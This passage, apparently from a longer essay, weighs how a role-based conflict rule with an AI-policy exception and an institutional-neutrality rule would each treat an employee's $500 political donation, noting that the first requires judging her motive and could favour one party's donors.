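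The donation is nearly as hard a case. The role-based rule makes an exception for AI policy, so somebody has to judge her motive. Federal records list her name and the amount but not her reason, and two colleagues who gave the same candidate $500 could get different verdicts depending on how they explained it. If most candidates with strong AI bills belonged to one party, the exception would also favour that party's donors. Institutional neutrality avoids the question as long as she gives her own money, because it restricts only what her employer does.
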